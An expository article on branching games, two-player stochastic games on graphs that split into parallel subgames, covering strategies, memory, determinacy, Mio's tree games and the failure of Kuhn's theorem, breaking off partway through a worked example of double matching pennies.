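# Games that split into parallel subgames: strategies that use the full history of one subgame and see nothing of the others

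## What are a history, a strategy and memory in a game on a graph?

A branching game is a game between two opponents on a graph, in which play can split into parallel subgames. A player moving in one subgame may use its full history, back to the start of the game, but nothing that happens in the others. Mio introduced these games as "tree games" to give meaning to the formulas of a logic for probabilistic systems. Przybyłko (2018), in *Stochastic games and their complexities*, then studied when branching games have a value and whether it can be computed. They extend an older kind of game in which a single token moves about a graph and never splits. Most questions about branching games first arose for the one-token game, where the answers are known and mostly favorable.

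Computer scientists use games on graphs to reason about systems that must behave well whatever their surroundings do. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) gives the example of an automated dam. One player decides when to release water, and the other represents rain, drought and requests for power. A designer who wants a guarantee has to plan as if the second player were trying to cause a flood. Nobody knows how many requests the dam will have to meet, so the model lets play go on forever.

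By convention the player who wants the objective met is Eve and her opponent is Adam. Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, trace the initials to the logical signs ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for all"). Nature makes the random moves. A graph with five vertices is enough to show all three at work:

| Vertex | Who moves | Where the token can go |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | Eve | Toll or Coin |
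| Toll | Adam | back to Fork, or on to Coin |
| Coin | Nature | Home or Ditch, with probability 1/2 each |
| Home | nobody | nowhere |
| Ditch | nobody | nowhere |

The token starts at Fork, and whoever owns the vertex under it moves it along an edge. Home and Ditch are terminal states, which have no successor, so the game stops there. A play is the complete route of the token. It may be finite or endless, and it is endless if Eve always chooses Toll and Adam always sends the token back. An objective is the set of plays that Eve wins. In this game, she wins if the token visits Toll at least once and ends at Home. Adam wins every other play, including the endless one.

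Bertrand and colleagues rule out terminal states by requiring every vertex to have an outgoing edge, so every play is infinite. In *Logic and Games*, Grädel allows dead ends and requires a strategy to choose a move only where a successor exists. The choice makes little difference, since adding an edge from Home back to Home converts a game from the second convention to the first.

A history is the finite path that the token has followed so far. When the token is at Fork, the history may be Fork, Fork–Toll–Fork, Fork–Toll–Fork–Toll–Fork, and so on. A strategy for Eve is a function that assigns one move to every history ending at one of her vertices, as *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) also defines it. Adam's strategies work the same way. Such a strategy is pure, meaning that it involves no chance. Players can also randomise, either separately at each history (a behavioural strategy)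 or once before play starts (a mixed strategy). The function must cover even the histories that Eve's own earlier moves rule out. Eve owns only one vertex here, but she must choose between two moves at each of infinitely many histories, so she has uncountably many pure strategies.

### Seeing everything and forgetting nothing

In a game of perfect information, all players see every move. A player with perfect recall never forgets her own past moves or any information she once had. The five-vertex game shows the difference between these two easily confused properties.

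Suppose first that Eve watches every move but chooses her own moves using only the token's current position. She then responds to every arrival at Fork as she did to the first. Now suppose instead that she remembers what she has seen, but sees the token only when it is at Fork. When it appears there a second time, she can work out that it has been at Toll, because Toll is the only vertex with an edge to Fork. With memory, she can therefore do everything in this game that she could do with a full view.

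Eve is lucky in this graph, but a hidden move often leaves no trace for her to remember. In a branching game, a player can base each move on the full history of its subgame but sees nothing of the other subgames. Having the full history looks like perfect memory, but Eve is the same player throughout, and she cannot recall in one subgame what she did in another. Przybyłko mentions a lack of perfect recall as well as of perfect information.

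### How much memory a strategy needs

A positional strategy depends only on the current vertex. Eve has exactly two. If she always chooses Toll, Adam can send the token back each time, and the play never ends. If she always chooses Coin, the token never passes Toll. Either way, she loses for certain against a hostile Adam, so she has to choose Toll on her first visit to Fork and Coin on her second. She then wins with probability 1/2, whatever Adam does. To play like this, she must remember one bit: whether the token has been at Toll.

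A finite-memory strategy is one that a finite automaton can carry out. In *Finite-memory strategies in two-player infinite games*, Le Roux and Thomasset (2022) give the automaton four parts: a finite set of memory states, an initial state, an update function that gives the new memory state after each round, and a decision function that gives the move. On a graph, the move may depend on the current vertex as well as the memory state. Eve's automaton has two states, 0 and 1. It starts in 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the token reaches Toll. At Fork, it picks Toll in state 0 and Coin in state 1.

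The same definition covers every amount of memory, as *On the Succinctness of Alternating Parity Good-for-Games Automata* (2020) sets out. With a single memory state, it gives the positional strategies. If the memory states are the histories themselves, it gives all strategies. Unbounded memory means that a strategy may depend on the entire history, however long.

Some games cannot be won with finite memory. Le Roux and Thomasset take an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that no computer program can generate, and let Eve win exactly if her moves spell it out. She has a winning strategy, which is to play the digits in order, and Adam cannot hinder her. But no program can carry out this strategy, and neither can a finite automaton, whose output here would eventually start to repeat. Eve needs to know only the length of the history, but that length grows without limit, so a finite machine cannot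 keep count.

### Value and determinacy

Once Eve has fixed a strategy σ and Adam a strategy τ, only Nature's moves remain open, and the pair has a definite probability p(σ, τ) that Eve wins. Each player's value is the best result that the player can guarantee when committing first:

Eve's value = sup_σ inf_τ p(σ, τ)

Adam's value = inf_τ sup_σ p(σ, τ)

In the first line, Eve announces a strategy and Adam picks the reply that is worst for her; in the second, Adam announces a strategy and Eve picks the reply that is best for her. The definitions use a supremum and infimum rather than a maximum and minimum because a best strategy may not exist. Eve's value never exceeds Adam's because, for any σ and τ, the least Eve can get with σ is at most p(σ, τ), which is at most the most she can get against τ. When the two values are equal, neither player loses anything by announcing a strategy first,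 and the game is called determined, with the common value as the value of the game.

The five-vertex game is determined with value 1/2. Eve's one-bit strategy guarantees her 1/2, and no strategy can give her more, because the token must pass Coin to reach Home and passes it only once. If Eve could use only positional strategies, her value would drop to 0. The value therefore depends on the class of strategies allowed as well as on the game.

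Determinacy can fail when a player moves without seeing what the other has done. For example, Adam places a penny under a cup, heads or tails up, and Eve guesses which side is up. With pure strategies, Eve's value is 0, because Adam can choose the opposite of any guess she announces, and Adam's value is 1, because Eve can match any side he announces. If the cup is glass, Eve can base her guess on what she sees, and both values are 1.

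### What perfect information guarantees

If Nature has no moves, each pair of pure strategies gives a certain win or a certain loss. Martin (2020), in *Determinacy of Infinitely Long Games*, calls such a game determined if one of the players has a winning strategy, which agrees with the definition by values. Perfect information does not make a game determined for every objective. *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (2025) notes that undetermined games exist even when each move is a choice between 0 and 1. Gale and Stewart used the axiom of choice to prove that such games exist, and according to *A Brief History of Determinacy* their proof therefore gave no game whose objective anyone could define.

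By Martin's theorem, published in 1975, every game with perfect information and a Borel objective is determined in pure strategies. The Borel sets, a very wide class, are the open sets and all sets built from them by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. An objective is open if every win for Eve is certain after finitely many moves, as it is when she wins by getting the token to Home by way of Toll. "The token visits a green vertex infinitely often" is also Borel, although no finite number of moves can settle whether it does. Bertrand and colleagues remark that every objective in their book is a very simple Borel set, and Przybyłko adds that the theorem still holds with random moves.

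Martin's theorem gives no bound on the complexity of the winning strategy. The game of the uncomputable sequence has a Borel objective and is therefore determined, but no program can carry out the winning strategy. Simpler strategies suffice for the narrower class of regular objectives, which are those that a finite automaton can recognise. *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies* (Büchi and Landweber, 1967), a report that became a journal article in 1969, proved that in every game with a regular objective one of the players has a winning strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. It also gave an algorithm that finds the winner and constructs the strategy. In the report's games, two players take turns choosing letters from finite alphabets, without a graph, but the result carries over to games on finite graphs. Later work followed the report in studying how simple a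 winning strategy can be as well as who has one.

Parity games can be won without memory. Emerson and Jutla, and independently Mostowski, proved that one of the players always has a positional winning strategy. Each vertex in a parity game has a natural number, its priority, and Eve wins an infinite play if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. To require infinitely many visits to a green vertex, give the green vertices priority 0 and all others priority 1. Przybyłko uses this convention, while Bertrand and colleagues use the largest recurring priority instead. Eve loses a play that settles into 3, 6, 3, 6 under the first convention and wins it under the second. Replacing each priority p with 2d − p, where d is the highest priority in use, translates between the two, because it reverses the order and keeps odd priorities odd and even ones even. The beginning of a play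 has no effect on the result, but this does not by itself explain why no memory is needed. Bertrand and colleagues describe a game with one vertex and two loops in which Eve must use both loops infinitely often. The beginning is just as irrelevant there, yet she needs two memory states to alternate between the loops.

Parity games also explain the memory in Büchi and Landweber's theorem. For any regular objective, there is a deterministic automaton that reads the play and accepts by a parity condition. Running it alongside the game gives a larger game whose vertices are all pairs of an original vertex and an automaton state. In the five-vertex game, this splits Fork in two, a Fork before Toll and a Fork after it, each with a fixed right move. The larger game is a parity game, so a positional strategy is enough. Eve can play that strategy on the original graph by keeping track of the automaton's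 state, so she needs no more memory states than the automaton has states.

### How an automaton accepts a tree

When a play splits, its complete record is a tree, and a regular objective becomes a set of infinite trees that a finite automaton recognises. Here, every node has a label, a left child and a right child. The automaton begins at the root in its initial state. At each node, its current state and the label determine which transitions are allowed, and each transition assigns one state to the left child and one to the right. A run is the assignment of states to nodes that results from choosing one allowed transition at every node. The automaton accepts the tree if there is a run in which every infinite path from the root satisfies the parity condition. For example, two states, "searching" with priority 1 and "done" with priority 0, are enough to recognise the trees that contain the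 label Home. At a searching node without the label, the automaton assigns "searching" to either child and "done" to the other. At a searching node with the label, or at any done node, it assigns "done" to both children. If Home never occurs, every run has a path on which the state is always "searching". That path has only priority 1, so it fails the parity condition and the automaton rejects the tree.

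Przybyłko also uses a game to define when an automaton accepts a tree. Eve chooses the transition at each node, and Adam chooses which child to go to next. The automaton accepts the tree exactly when Eve wins this parity game, which has one token and perfect information. Eve and Adam play it after the tree is complete, and both can see the whole tree. So in a branching game with a regular objective, the players lack information only while they are building the tree.

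## How does a game split into parallel subgames, and what can a strategy depend on?

The five-vertex game becomes a branching game if we add a starting vertex, Split, with edges to Fork and Coin. No player chooses an edge at Split. The game follows both edges at once and continues with two tokens, one starting at Fork and the other at Coin. Eve's objective concerns the two tokens together. It might require both to end at Home, or exactly one. Mio (2012) gave the general definition in *Probabilistic Modal μ-Calculus with Independent Product*, and later papers have kept nearly all of it.

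### From paths to trees

Mio's arena is a directed graph with finitely or countably many vertices. Every vertex belongs to exactly one of four classes, which are Eve's, Adam's, Nature's and the branching vertices. A function π assigns to each of Nature's vertices a probability distribution over its successors. Eve, Adam and Nature move as in the one-token game, but at a branching vertex nobody acts, and the play splits into one subgame for each successor.

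Mio calls a path completed if it is infinite or ends at a terminal state. A completed path records the whole play in a game with one token, but only one thread of the play in a branching game, where the full record is a tree.

Mio defines these trees as sets of finite paths. All the paths in a tree start at the same vertex, and the tree contains every prefix of each path. Each node is a path through the graph, so many nodes can end at the same vertex. For example, the graph has only one Coin vertex, but Split–Coin and Split–Fork–Coin are different nodes.

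A branching play is a tree of this kind that obeys two rules. A path that ends at a vertex of Eve's, Adam's or Nature's has exactly one continuation in the tree, unless the vertex is terminal. A path that ends at a branching vertex has all its continuations. Suppose that Eve moves straight from Fork to Coin, that this token then lands in Ditch, and that the other reaches Home. The branching play consists of six paths:

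- Split
- Split–Fork
- Split–Coin
- Split–Fork–Coin
- Split–Coin–Home
- Split–Fork–Coin–Ditch

Even a small graph can produce infinitely many threads. Suppose a branching vertex called Again has two edges, one to Coin and one back to itself. Each time a token is at Again, it splits into two, one that moves to Coin and one that returns to Again and splits once more. The resulting tree has one infinite branch, with infinitely many short threads leaving it. Each short thread passes through Coin with a history of a different length.

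### Nature's choices and independent threads

For each pair of strategies, Mio gathers all the moves that Nature might make into one tree, the Markov branching play. It follows the same rules as a branching play, except that it includes every continuation of a path that ends at one of Nature's vertices. The tree therefore forks both at branching vertices, where all the continuations will happen, and at Nature's vertices, where only one will. If Eve moves straight to Coin in the example, the Markov branching play has eight paths and contains four branching plays, one for each pair of results at Coin.

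The probabilities come from a short formula. Let M be a Markov branching play and let F be a finite tree, which serves as a partial record of a branching play and so contains at most one continuation for each of Nature's moves. The probability that the finished play will contain F is

P_M(F) = the product of π(v)(w) over all steps in F from a vertex v of Nature's to a successor w, if F lies inside M

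P_M(F) = 0 otherwise

By a standard extension theorem, these numbers determine a unique probability measure on the set of all branching plays.

The partial record in which both tokens reach Home contains two of Nature's steps, so its probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The record in which the token from Split–Coin reaches Home and the other token's outcome is still open has probability 1/2. Given that the first token reaches Home, the second therefore does so with probability 1/2, as it would if the first did not exist. Both tokens use the same vertex of the graph, but the formula has a separate factor for each visit, so Nature tosses a new coin each time. In the game with Again, the first n tokens all miss Home with probability 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so at least one token arrives with probability 1. Mio opens the paper with a game of the same shape and value.

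*On the Complexity of Branching Games with Regular Conditions* (Przybyłko and Skrzypczak, 2016) obtains the same measure by a different construction. Every vertex has a left and a right successor. Before the game starts, Nature draws a number between 0 and 1 for every possible history, uniformly and independently. A token at one of Nature's vertices goes left if the number for its history is smaller than the probability of going left, and otherwise right. Different threads have different histories, so they use independently drawn numbers.

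All this makes the threads probabilistically independent, but Eve could still watch one token while she moves the other. Mio's thesis, *Game Semantics for Probabilistic Modal µ-Calculi* (2012), rules this out in the definition of a strategy and calls the restriction "epistemic independence".

### The strategy function and its blank

Write E(v) for the set of successors of a vertex v, and last(h) for the last vertex of a finite path h. A pure strategy for Eve is a function σ that has a value for every finite path h ending at one of her vertices, where

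σ(h) is a vertex in E(last(h)), if that set is not empty

σ(h) = •, if it is empty

Adam's strategies are functions of the same kind on the paths that end at his vertices.

The blank symbol • is needed because every vertex must belong to one of the four classes, even a vertex with no successors, such as Home. It makes no difference which class Home belongs to, as Mio remarks about a similar board. If it belongs to Eve, her function needs a value for every path that ends there, and that value is the blank. Eve cannot use the blank to pass or to end a thread early, because she must choose a successor wherever one exists. Nature's vertices always have at least one successor, because their probabilities must add up to 1. A branching vertex may be terminal, in which case it produces no subgames.

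When a thread reaches a terminal state, it ends and the others continue. The token that starts at Coin stops after one toss, while Eve and Adam may send the other token back and forth between Fork and Toll forever. The end of a thread does not decide who wins. Many authors make a player who gets stuck lose, but Mio uses the objective to determine the winner from the whole tree.

Later papers avoid the blank by letting no thread end. In *Tree games with regular objectives* (Przybyłko, 2014), every vertex has exactly two successors. Przybyłko and Skrzypczak also give every vertex a left and a right successor, which may be the same vertex. A terminal state then becomes a branching vertex whose two successors are both itself. Przybyłko and Skrzypczak use such an idle vertex in their examples for the rest of the play, when nothing more happens. A token that arrives there splits at every step,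 so after n steps it has become 2ⁿ tokens, all at that vertex, and no player has any decisions left to make. As in the one-token game, only the wording of the objective changes, from "the thread ends" to "the thread reaches the idle vertex".

The restriction to two successors has more effect. A choice among three vertices can still be made as two choices in a row. But a vertex on Mio's boards may have infinitely many successors, so a player can pick any natural number in a single move. With two successors per vertex, the player has to count up to the number, and may never stop. In the thesis, Mio builds such a counter on a finite board: a player who goes round a loop n times and then leaves has picked n + 1, and one who never leaves has picked 0. The objective has to give the endless thread a meaning of its own.

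Przybyłko's 2014 paper also uses a blank, ♭, which is easy to confuse with Mio's •. The ♭ labels tree nodes and marks a part of the tree that is missing because a player moved the other way, while • marks the end of a path that never had a continuation.

### What a player knows

The definition limits a player's information only through the input of σ, which is a single path. When Eve moves a token, she may use every vertex it has passed, and so every move that she, Adam or Nature made along its path, including those before the split. She may not use the positions of the other tokens, whether any of them have finished, or her own moves with them since they separated. The same holds for Adam. As Przybyłko stresses, two threads share only the path from the start to the branching vertex where they separated.

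In the thesis, Mio first states this definition of a strategy for games with a single token and later reuses it unchanged for games that split. With one token, the path so far is the whole history of the play, so a function of the path can use all of it. After a split, the path is only one of several branches, so under the same definition the players see only part of the history.

If a game has no branching vertices, every path in a branching play has at most one continuation, so the tree consists of one completed path and its prefixes. Branching plays therefore correspond one to one to ordinary plays. A Markov branching play is an ordinary Markov chain drawn as a tree, and strategies map finite paths to successors as usual. Mio concludes that the game is an ordinary stochastic game. The thesis adds that branching vertices may remain, provided that none has more than one successor. Such a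 game never has a second thread hidden from the players, so Martin's theorem applies.

No move can depend on another thread, so the order in which the tokens move does not matter, and Przybyłko does not specify it. Eve can count the steps of the token she is moving, but she cannot tell from that count how far the other tokens have moved.

She can still plan for all the threads, because a single function sets her moves in every thread and she chooses it before the game begins. If she wants one token to go to Home and the other to Ditch, she writes both moves into the function. Her ignorance matters only when the right move in one thread depends on something she cannot know in advance, such as a coin toss or a move of Adam's in another thread.

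Mio concedes that it is "a bit odd" to imagine a person who plays several subgames and ignores in each what she is doing in the others. The thesis offers a better picture, adapted from an account of the views of the mathematician David Blackwell. A chess player who cannot attend a game sends a deputy with instructions for every situation that might arise, and the deputy follows them exactly. A deputy who reaches a branching vertex calls in as many new deputies as necessary and gives them all the same instructions. Each of them then plays one of the subgames alone.

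### Two strategies, one tree

A strategy σ for Eve and a strategy τ for Adam leave exactly one possible Markov branching play. Mio's construction starts with the path that consists of the initial vertex alone, and then extends every path h that it has produced:

1. If h ends at a vertex of Eve's that has successors, add the continuation to σ(h).
2. If h ends at a vertex of Adam's that has successors, add the continuation to τ(h).
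3. If h ends at a vertex of Nature's or at a branching vertex, add the continuations to all its successors.
4. If h ends at a terminal state, add nothing.

Once the strategies σ and τ are fixed, the players have no choices left. If Nature owns no vertices, the result is a branching play, and Eve either wins it or does not. If Nature owns some vertices, the result is a tree M with a probability measure, and Eve wins with probability P_M(Φ), where Φ is her objective. This probability is the number p(σ, τ) used to define the two players' values, so the definitions of the values and of determinacy are the same as in games with one token.

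The number exists only if the measure assigns a probability to Φ. Different pairs of strategies give different measures, so Mio requires the objective to be universally measurable, meaning that every Borel probability measure on the set of branching plays can assign it a probability. Gogacz, Michalewski, Mio and Skrzypczak proved that all regular objectives satisfy this condition, and Przybyłko and Skrzypczak rely on their theorem.

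A board from Mio's thesis, here with different names, is small enough to list everything. Split is a branching vertex with edges to East and West. Eve owns both of these, and from each of them she can move to Home or to Ditch, where the thread ends. Adam and Nature have no moves. From Split, Eve has four pure strategies, and each leads to a tree with two complete threads:

| Move at Split–East | Move at Split–West | Threads of the resulting tree |
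|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | Split–East–Home and Split–West–Home |
| Home | Ditch | Split–East–Home and Split–West–Ditch |
| Ditch | Home | Split–East–Ditch and Split–West–Home |
| Ditch | Ditch | Split–East–Ditch and Split–West–Ditch |

Strictly speaking, Eve has sixteen functions on this board under Mio's definition. The definition covers paths from every starting vertex, so each function must also specify what she would do if the game began at East or at West. Those two extra values don't affect a game that begins at Split.

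Suppose that Eve wins if exactly one token ends at Home. Przybyłko mentions conditions like this, which relate the threads to one another, as an example of what regular objectives can express. Eve wins with the second and third strategies in the table, and she doesn't need to know what happens at West when she moves at East. If Adam owns West instead, the same four trees are possible, but Eve controls only the first column and Adam only the second, so Eve has to guess Adam's move at West when she moves at East.

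### Strategies as trees

Przybyłko and Skrzypczak also describe strategies as trees rather than functions. The unfolding of the board is an infinite tree that contains every sequence of left and right turns a token could take. Eve forms a pure strategy by removing one of the two branches at each of her own nodes, and only there. Adam and Nature form theirs in the same way at their own nodes. The play is the intersection of the three resulting trees.

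The intersection always has the right shape. At each of Eve's nodes, Eve has kept one branch and Adam and Nature have kept both, so one remains. The same holds at Adam's nodes and at Nature's, with the roles exchanged. At a branching node nobody has cut anything, so both branches remain. Without Nature's tree, the intersection of Eve's tree and Adam's is the Markov branching play, because both branches remain wherever Nature has to move.

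On the board with East and West, L leads from Split to East and R leads to West. From either vertex, L leads to Home and R to Ditch, so LL reaches Home through East and RR reaches Ditch through West. If Eve owns East and plays Home there, while Adam owns West, her tree omits LR but keeps both of Adam's options, RL and RR. If Adam plays Ditch, his tree omits RL but keeps both of Eve's options, LL and LR. The intersection of the two trees keeps LL and RR, so one token is at Home and the other in Ditch. If Eve owns both vertices, Adam has no choices and his only strategy is the entire unfolding, so each of her four strategies is identical to the play it produces.

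Eve's strategy tree leaves out the histories that her own earlier moves rule out, whereas a function must still assign them values. In the original five-vertex game, "go to Coin on the first visit to Fork" is a single tree. As a function it has infinitely many versions, which differ only in what Eve would do on later visits that can never happen. All these versions give the same play against any given opponent, so one tree can represent them all. On a finite board, a finite automaton can recognise Eve's strategies just as it recognises plays, since both are now trees of the same kind.

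### Two threads at the same vertex

On one kind of board, how we write down a history affects what Eve can do. Suppose both branches of Split lead to the same vertex, Gate, which belongs to Eve and has edges to Home and Ditch. Whether she can send one token to Home and the other to Ditch depends on what the written history records.

If histories are sequences of directions, she can send the two tokens different ways. One token has the history L and the other R, so her function can have a different value for each. She has four strategies, as on the board with East and West. If histories are sequences of vertices, both tokens have the history Split–Gate. Her function has only one value for that history, so both tokens must go the same way and she has only two strategies. An objective that requires the tokens to end in different places is easy in the first case and impossible in the second.

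Mio's definition uses vertices, but the second case never arises under it. The edges of the arena form a set of pairs, so the pair (Split, Gate) can occur only once. The nodes of a tree form a set of paths, so the path Split–Gate can also occur only once. Split therefore has a single successor, and there is no second token. Any two threads are different paths, so Eve may treat them differently, even if they later meet at the same vertex. In the first example, the two tokens that reach Coin arrive by different routes, so if Coin belonged to Eve, she could send one to Home and the other to Ditch.

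Przybyłko remarks in the 2014 paper that strategies on directions are equivalent to strategies on vertex paths. This is true for the games in that paper, where every vertex has two different successors. If a vertex has only one successor, Przybyłko duplicates that successor. Gate would become Gate 1 and Gate 2, so the two tokens would have different vertex paths and the equivalence would hold. The 2016 definition allows the left and right successors to coincide. This makes no difference at the idle vertex, because nobody moves there, but the equivalence fails at a vertex like Gate. In that case, a strategy can depend on the directions taken, because Przybyłko and Skrzypczak define strategies on directions.

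The tokens that leave a branching vertex have different histories, although the tokens themselves are "indistinguishable", as Przybyłko writes in 2014 and again in the thesis of 2018. A player who knows a token's history knows which way it went at every split and may act on that knowledge. Eve has to treat two tokens at Gate alike only if she must play a positional strategy, which depends only on the current vertex.

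## What does a player lose by not seeing the other subgames?

The game on the board with East and West becomes matching pennies, the guessing game with a coin under a cup, if Eve owns East, Adam owns West, and Eve wins when both tokens end at the same vertex. Mio gives this example with 0 and 1 in place of Home and Ditch.

As with the cup, Eve's pure value is 0 and Adam's is 1, so whoever commits first to a pure strategy loses. Adam moves in the other thread, and Eve's history at East is always Split–East. Her strategy therefore contains a single move, which cannot depend on his.

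A player who has to commit to a strategy can do better by randomizing. If Eve tosses a fair coin to choose between Home and Ditch, she wins with probability 1/2 whatever Adam does. Adam can hold her to 1/2 in the same way.

### Two ways to randomise

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Eve draws one pure strategy before play starts and follows it in every thread. A behavioural strategy assigns to each own history a probability distribution over the successors of its last vertex. Eve then makes an independent random choice whenever she has to move a token. A pure strategy is a special case of both, with every probability equal to 0 or 1.

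Eve can turn any behavioural strategy into a mixed one by tossing the coins for all her own histories before the game and writing down the results. The list is a randomly drawn pure strategy. This works because she needs each coin at most once, since a token's history grows with every step and no two tokens have the same history. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove the general result in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall* for games in which no play passes twice through the same information set, a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart. Without this condition the result can fail, as with Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver, who comes to two exits and cannot tell which one he is at. His only pure strategies are to leave at the first exit or to pass both, so no mixture of them makes him leave at the second. If he tosses a fair coin at each exit, he leaves at the second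 with probability 1/4.

The two ways of randomising are equivalent in matching pennies because each player moves only once, but they differ when a player has to move in several threads.

### Six values and their order

If Eve uses a mixed strategy μ and Adam a mixed strategy ν, they draw their pure strategies independently, and Eve's probability of winning is the average

p(μ, ν) = ∫∫ p(σ, τ) dμ(σ) dν(τ)

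With three classes of strategy, each player has three values. For a class X, which may be the pure, the behavioural or the mixed strategies, they are

Eve's value = sup over σ in X of inf over pure τ of p(σ, τ)

Adam's value = inf over τ in X of sup over pure σ of p(σ, τ)

The player who commits first may randomise, but the definitions allow only pure replies. Przybyłko and Skrzypczak prove that this restriction makes no difference. Suppose Adam knows Eve's mixed strategy μ. Each of his pure replies τ gives her some probability p(μ, τ) of winning. If he replies with a mixed strategy, her probability is a weighted average of these numbers, by Fubini's theorem. An average cannot lie below the infimum of the numbers in it, so Adam cannot do better by randomising. This also covers behavioural replies, which are a kind of mixed reply. Similarly, Eve cannot do better by randomising her replies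 to Adam, because an average cannot lie above the supremum.

The six values always come in the same order:

Adam's pure ≥ Adam's behavioural ≥ Adam's mixed ≥ Eve's mixed ≥ Eve's behavioural ≥ Eve's pure

The first two inequalities hold because Adam wants the lowest number he can guarantee, and a larger class of strategies can only lower it. Every pure strategy is behavioural, and every behavioural strategy is in effect mixed. The last two hold because Eve wants the highest number, and a larger class can only raise it. For the one in the middle, take any mixed strategies μ and ν. By the argument about averages,

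inf over pure τ of p(μ, τ) ≤ p(μ, ν) ≤ sup over pure σ of p(σ, ν)

The left side depends only on μ and the right side only on ν, so the inequality still holds when we replace the left side with its supremum over Eve's choices of μ and the right side with its infimum over Adam's choices of ν. These are Eve's mixed value and Adam's mixed value, respectively.

If the two pure values are equal, all six values are equal, so a game determined in pure strategies is also determined in behavioural and mixed strategies. The converse fails in matching pennies, where the pure values are 1 and 0 but the behavioural and mixed values are all 1/2. In some branching games, even the two mixed values differ.

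If Adam owns no vertices, all six values coincide, as Przybyłko and Skrzypczak note. Adam then has only one strategy, to do nothing, so both pure values are the best probability that Eve can get from a pure strategy. Without an opponent, Eve gains nothing by randomizing, even if she moves in many threads and Nature tosses coins in others.

### Kuhn's theorem and the step that fails

Game theorists rarely need to distinguish mixed from behavioural values, because of a theorem Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. Two strategies of a player are equivalent if they lead to each position with the same probability, whatever the opponents do. Kuhn's theorem says that a finite game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that Kuhn proved both directions,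 while most textbooks prove only that perfect recall is sufficient.

Robert Aumann extended the theorem to infinite games in a 1961 memorandum, published in 1964. The main difficulty is that a game may have too many pure strategies for a random choice among them to give every outcome a defined probability. In a bargaining example by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, one player proposes a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the other accepts exactly the numbers in a set so irregular that it has no length, so the probability of acceptance is undefined. Aumann avoided this by treating a mixed strategy as a random variable, and proved that perfect recall is sufficient when games go on forever and the opponents' strategies are fixed. Schwarz proved in 1974, under mild further assumptions, that it is also necessary. The bargaining problem does not arise on Mio's boards, where the vertices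 and the own histories are both countable.

The usual proof that perfect recall is sufficient converts a mixed strategy μ into a behavioural one. At an own history h, Eve chooses the successor w with the probability that μ would lead her to w, given the moves she has already made:

probability of w at h = μ(Eve makes her moves in h and then goes to w) / μ(Eve makes her moves in h)

(If the denominator is 0, she never reaches h and any choice will do.) Suppose that a play with one token contains three moves of Eve's. The behavioural strategy makes all three with probability

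μ(first) × μ(first two)/μ(first) × μ(all three)/μ(first two) = μ(all three)

The numerator at each move cancels the denominator at the next, leaving the probability under the original mixed strategy. This cancellation is the step that needs perfect recall. It works because at each move Eve knows all her earlier moves.

In a branching game, the cancellation still works along any single thread, but the play is a tree, and its probability depends on all the threads together. Suppose Eve owns both East and West, and tosses one fair coin before the game to decide whether both tokens go to Home or both go to Ditch. The formula gives a probability of 1/2 for Home at East and 1/2 for Home at West, so each token alone behaves exactly as it does under the mixed strategy. But the two choices are now independent, so the tokens end in different places half the time, which never happens under the mixed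 strategy.

No other behavioural strategy does better. Mio considers a player who chooses Home with probability λ₁ in one thread and λ₂ in the other. The tokens end in different places with probability

λ₁(1 − λ₂) + λ₂(1 − λ₁)

This is 0 only if both probabilities are 0 or both are 1, and then Eve is not randomising at all.

Eve lacks perfect recall here, although she knows the entire history of each token. According to Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, perfect recall requires that a player remembers her moves and what she knew, and that past, present and future have a clear meaning for her. The game does not specify whether Eve moves first at East or at West, and whichever move she makes first, she has forgotten it when she makes the other.

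Their paper also gives a test that does not involve time. It represents each choice by the set of complete plays that remain possible after it. A game has perfect recall exactly when, for any two overlapping choices of the same player, one set contains the other. "Home at East" leaves two plays possible, one with both tokens at Home and one with only the East token there. "Home at West" also leaves two, one with both tokens at Home and one with only the West token there. The sets share one play but neither contains the other, so the game fails the test. Two moves in the same thread pass it, because everything that remains possible after the later move was already possible after the earlier one. Matching pennies also passes, because each player makes only one decision and its two options exclude each other.

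*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) proves both directions of the theorem for games without a fixed order of moves, and the threads have no fixed order either. In its model, a player acts through several agents, one for each decision. For a player who takes a sequence of decisions, perfect recall means that each agent knows everything the earlier agents knew and did. Eve's agents at East and West know only their own paths, so whichever we put first, the other does not know what it did, and Eve does not have perfect recall.

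### Two bits each

The failure of Kuhn's theorem changes the values once Eve has an opponent who can exploit it. In the following game, the starting vertex splits into two branching vertices, and each of these splits again, so there are four threads. Eve chooses bits x₁ and x₂ in two of the threads, and Adam chooses bits x₃ and x₄ in the other two. Eve wins if x₃ and x₄ differ, or if all four bits agree.

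Przybyłko called this game "double matching pennies" when defending the thesis in 2019, and credited it to Mio. The name fits. Adam has no chance unless his two bits are equal, and if they are, Eve has to match both. With Eve's bits across the top and Adam's down the side, 1 marks a win for Eve:

| Adam's x₃x₄ | Eve plays 00 | Eve plays 01 | Eve plays 10 | Eve plays 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
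| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The six values, from Adam's pure value down to Eve's, are 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0.

Every row contains a 1, so Eve can win against any bits that Adam announces, and Adam's pure value is 1. Every column contains a 0, so Eve's pure value is 0.

**Mixed strategies.** Suppose Eve plays 00 or 11 with probability 1/2 each. She wins half the time against Adam's 00 or 11 and always against 01 or 10, so she wins with probability at least 1/2 whatever Adam plays. If Adam uses the same mix, Eve wins half the time with 00 or 11 and never with 01 or 10, so she wins with probability at most 1/2. Eve's mixed value is therefore at least 1/2 and Adam's is at most 1/2. Since Adam's is never less than Eve's, both equal 1/2.

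**Eve's behavioural strategies.** Eve now has to toss a separate coin for each bit. Let p₁ be the probability that x₁ is 0, and p₂ the probability that x₂ is 0. Against Adam's four pure replies, she wins with these probabilities:

- against 00: p₁p₂
- against 01 or 10: 1
- against 11: (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

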